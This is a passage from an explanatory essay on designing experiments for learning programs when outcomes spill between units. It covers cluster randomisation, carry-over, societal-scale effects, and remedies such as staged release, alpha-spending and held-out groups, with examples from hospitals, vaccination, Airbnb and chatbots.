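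These figures assume that the number of states stays at ten, but describing a larger unit usually takes more. If the state also records ten levels of resistance in the town, S rises from 10 to 100. The first term then grows by another factor of about three and the second by a factor of 100. If the hospital treats 100 patients at once, each at one of ten grades of illness, their grades alone can combine in 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

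Smaller mergers raise the first term less, and putting two patients in one episode raises it by only 41%. But if each patient can leave spores in a hospital bed for the next, pairing patients doesn't make the episodes independent, because the second patient of one pair can infect the first patient of the next. An episode would have to continue until something broke the chain, such as a cleaning thorough enough to remove the spores.

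Experimenters face a similar trade-off, because larger clusters reduce the error from interference but leave fewer units, which makes the estimate less precise. *Causal clustering* (Viviano, Lei and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for choosing clusters to minimise the estimate's worst-case error. In some cases, the method favours randomising individuals despite the interference. A learner could reasonably treat individuals as separate units too when carry-over is weak.

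### Effects that no larger unit contains

Cluster randomisation works best when units are closely linked within their cluster and have few links outside it, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). Homes in Paris and Tokyo form fairly separate clusters because few guests choose between the two cities. Neighbouring towns are less separate for infections because people travel between them.

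Damage to reputation and public trust can spread between clusters however far apart they are. Jesse Gelsinger's death in Pennsylvania led a drug company to halt its trials of treatments for another disease, and people all over the United States could read about Tuskegee. Alsan and Wanamaker compared people by their distance from Tuskegee, so they could not have detected mistrust that spread evenly across the country.

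Language is as hard to divide into independent units. A company could assign one chatbot to Leeds and another to Bristol, but people in both cities listen to the same podcasts and read the same web. Switching the whole country between chatbots would not help either, because people would keep the phrases they had learned from the previous one. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carry-over and complex interactions between users or regions among the conditions that can make switchbacks unsuitable.

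Some effects stay within one country. An FDA suspension, for example, applies only to trials under American rules. But if the effects reach everyone in a society, the smallest unit that contains them is the whole society. There is then only one episode, so the regret bound is uninformative and the program has no fresh society in which to use what it has learned.

A whole deployment is a slightly more practical unit, because a company or hospital can deploy a program more than once. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers deploy a learning program, analyse its data, revise it and deploy it again. If each deployment lasts a year, a decade provides ten episodes. Gazi and colleagues also point out that society and health technology can change within a few years, so the episodes are unlikely to be alike. They may not be independent either, because people who disliked the first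 version may refuse the second.

### Partial remedies

When no larger unit is practical, there are still ways to repair part of the problem.

| Remedy | Condition it helps to restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring outcomes later | Complete loss | Harm to other people |
| Including a price for harm to others | Complete loss | Harm that nobody has measured |
| Releasing in stages, with a stopping rule | Continuation | Harm that is slow or appears only at scale |
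| Keeping a held-out group | None, but it can reveal carry-over | Harm that also reaches the held-out group |

If the clinic measured outcomes later, it could include kidney damage that appears a year after treatment. But with 1,000 patients a year, it would treat about 1,000 people before it learned the full result for the first. With a shorter wait, it would learn faster but miss more of the harm.

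The reward can be adjusted for harms or benefits to other people, and a cluster experiment can help to estimate the size of the adjustment. In the half-vaccinated towns, the reward for each dose should include credit for the 0.20 cases it prevents, on average, among people other than the recipient. This estimate is sound only if the effects stay within each town and appear before the experiment ends. Even the correct adjustment doesn't restore independent start or stable response, because any resistance the program causes still affects later patients.

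Staged release limits how many people a bad policy can reach before anyone notices. If a new policy severely harms one user in 1,000, a first stage with 10,000 users would harm about ten people, while releasing it to a million users at once would harm about 1,000. Stopping early also makes it less likely that a disaster will close the whole programme.

The company should decide beforehand what result would make it stop. Frequent checks catch harm sooner but cause more false alarms. With ten evenly spaced checks, each using the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Shi and colleagues limited this risk in the ride-hailing test with *alpha-spending*, a method from clinical trials that divides a fixed total risk of a false alarm among the checks. They wanted to adopt a better policy early. A company trying to prevent serious harm might reasonably accept more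 false alarms, since a short pause usually does less harm than a disaster.

A small first stage of a release can't reveal every danger. If 1% of users get a chatbot that makes their writing more alike, the web as a whole barely changes, so the first stage could look harmless even if a full release would be harmful.

A held-out group goes without the new policy for a long time, so the company can compare results after the effects have built up. Airbnb had such a group of homes, which Holtz and colleagues excluded from their experiments. For antibiotics, the group would have to be a separate town, and the comparison would have to outlast the early period when the broad drug cures more people. To measure a chatbot's effect on language, the held-out group would have to avoid both the chatbot and everyone who had picked up its phrases.
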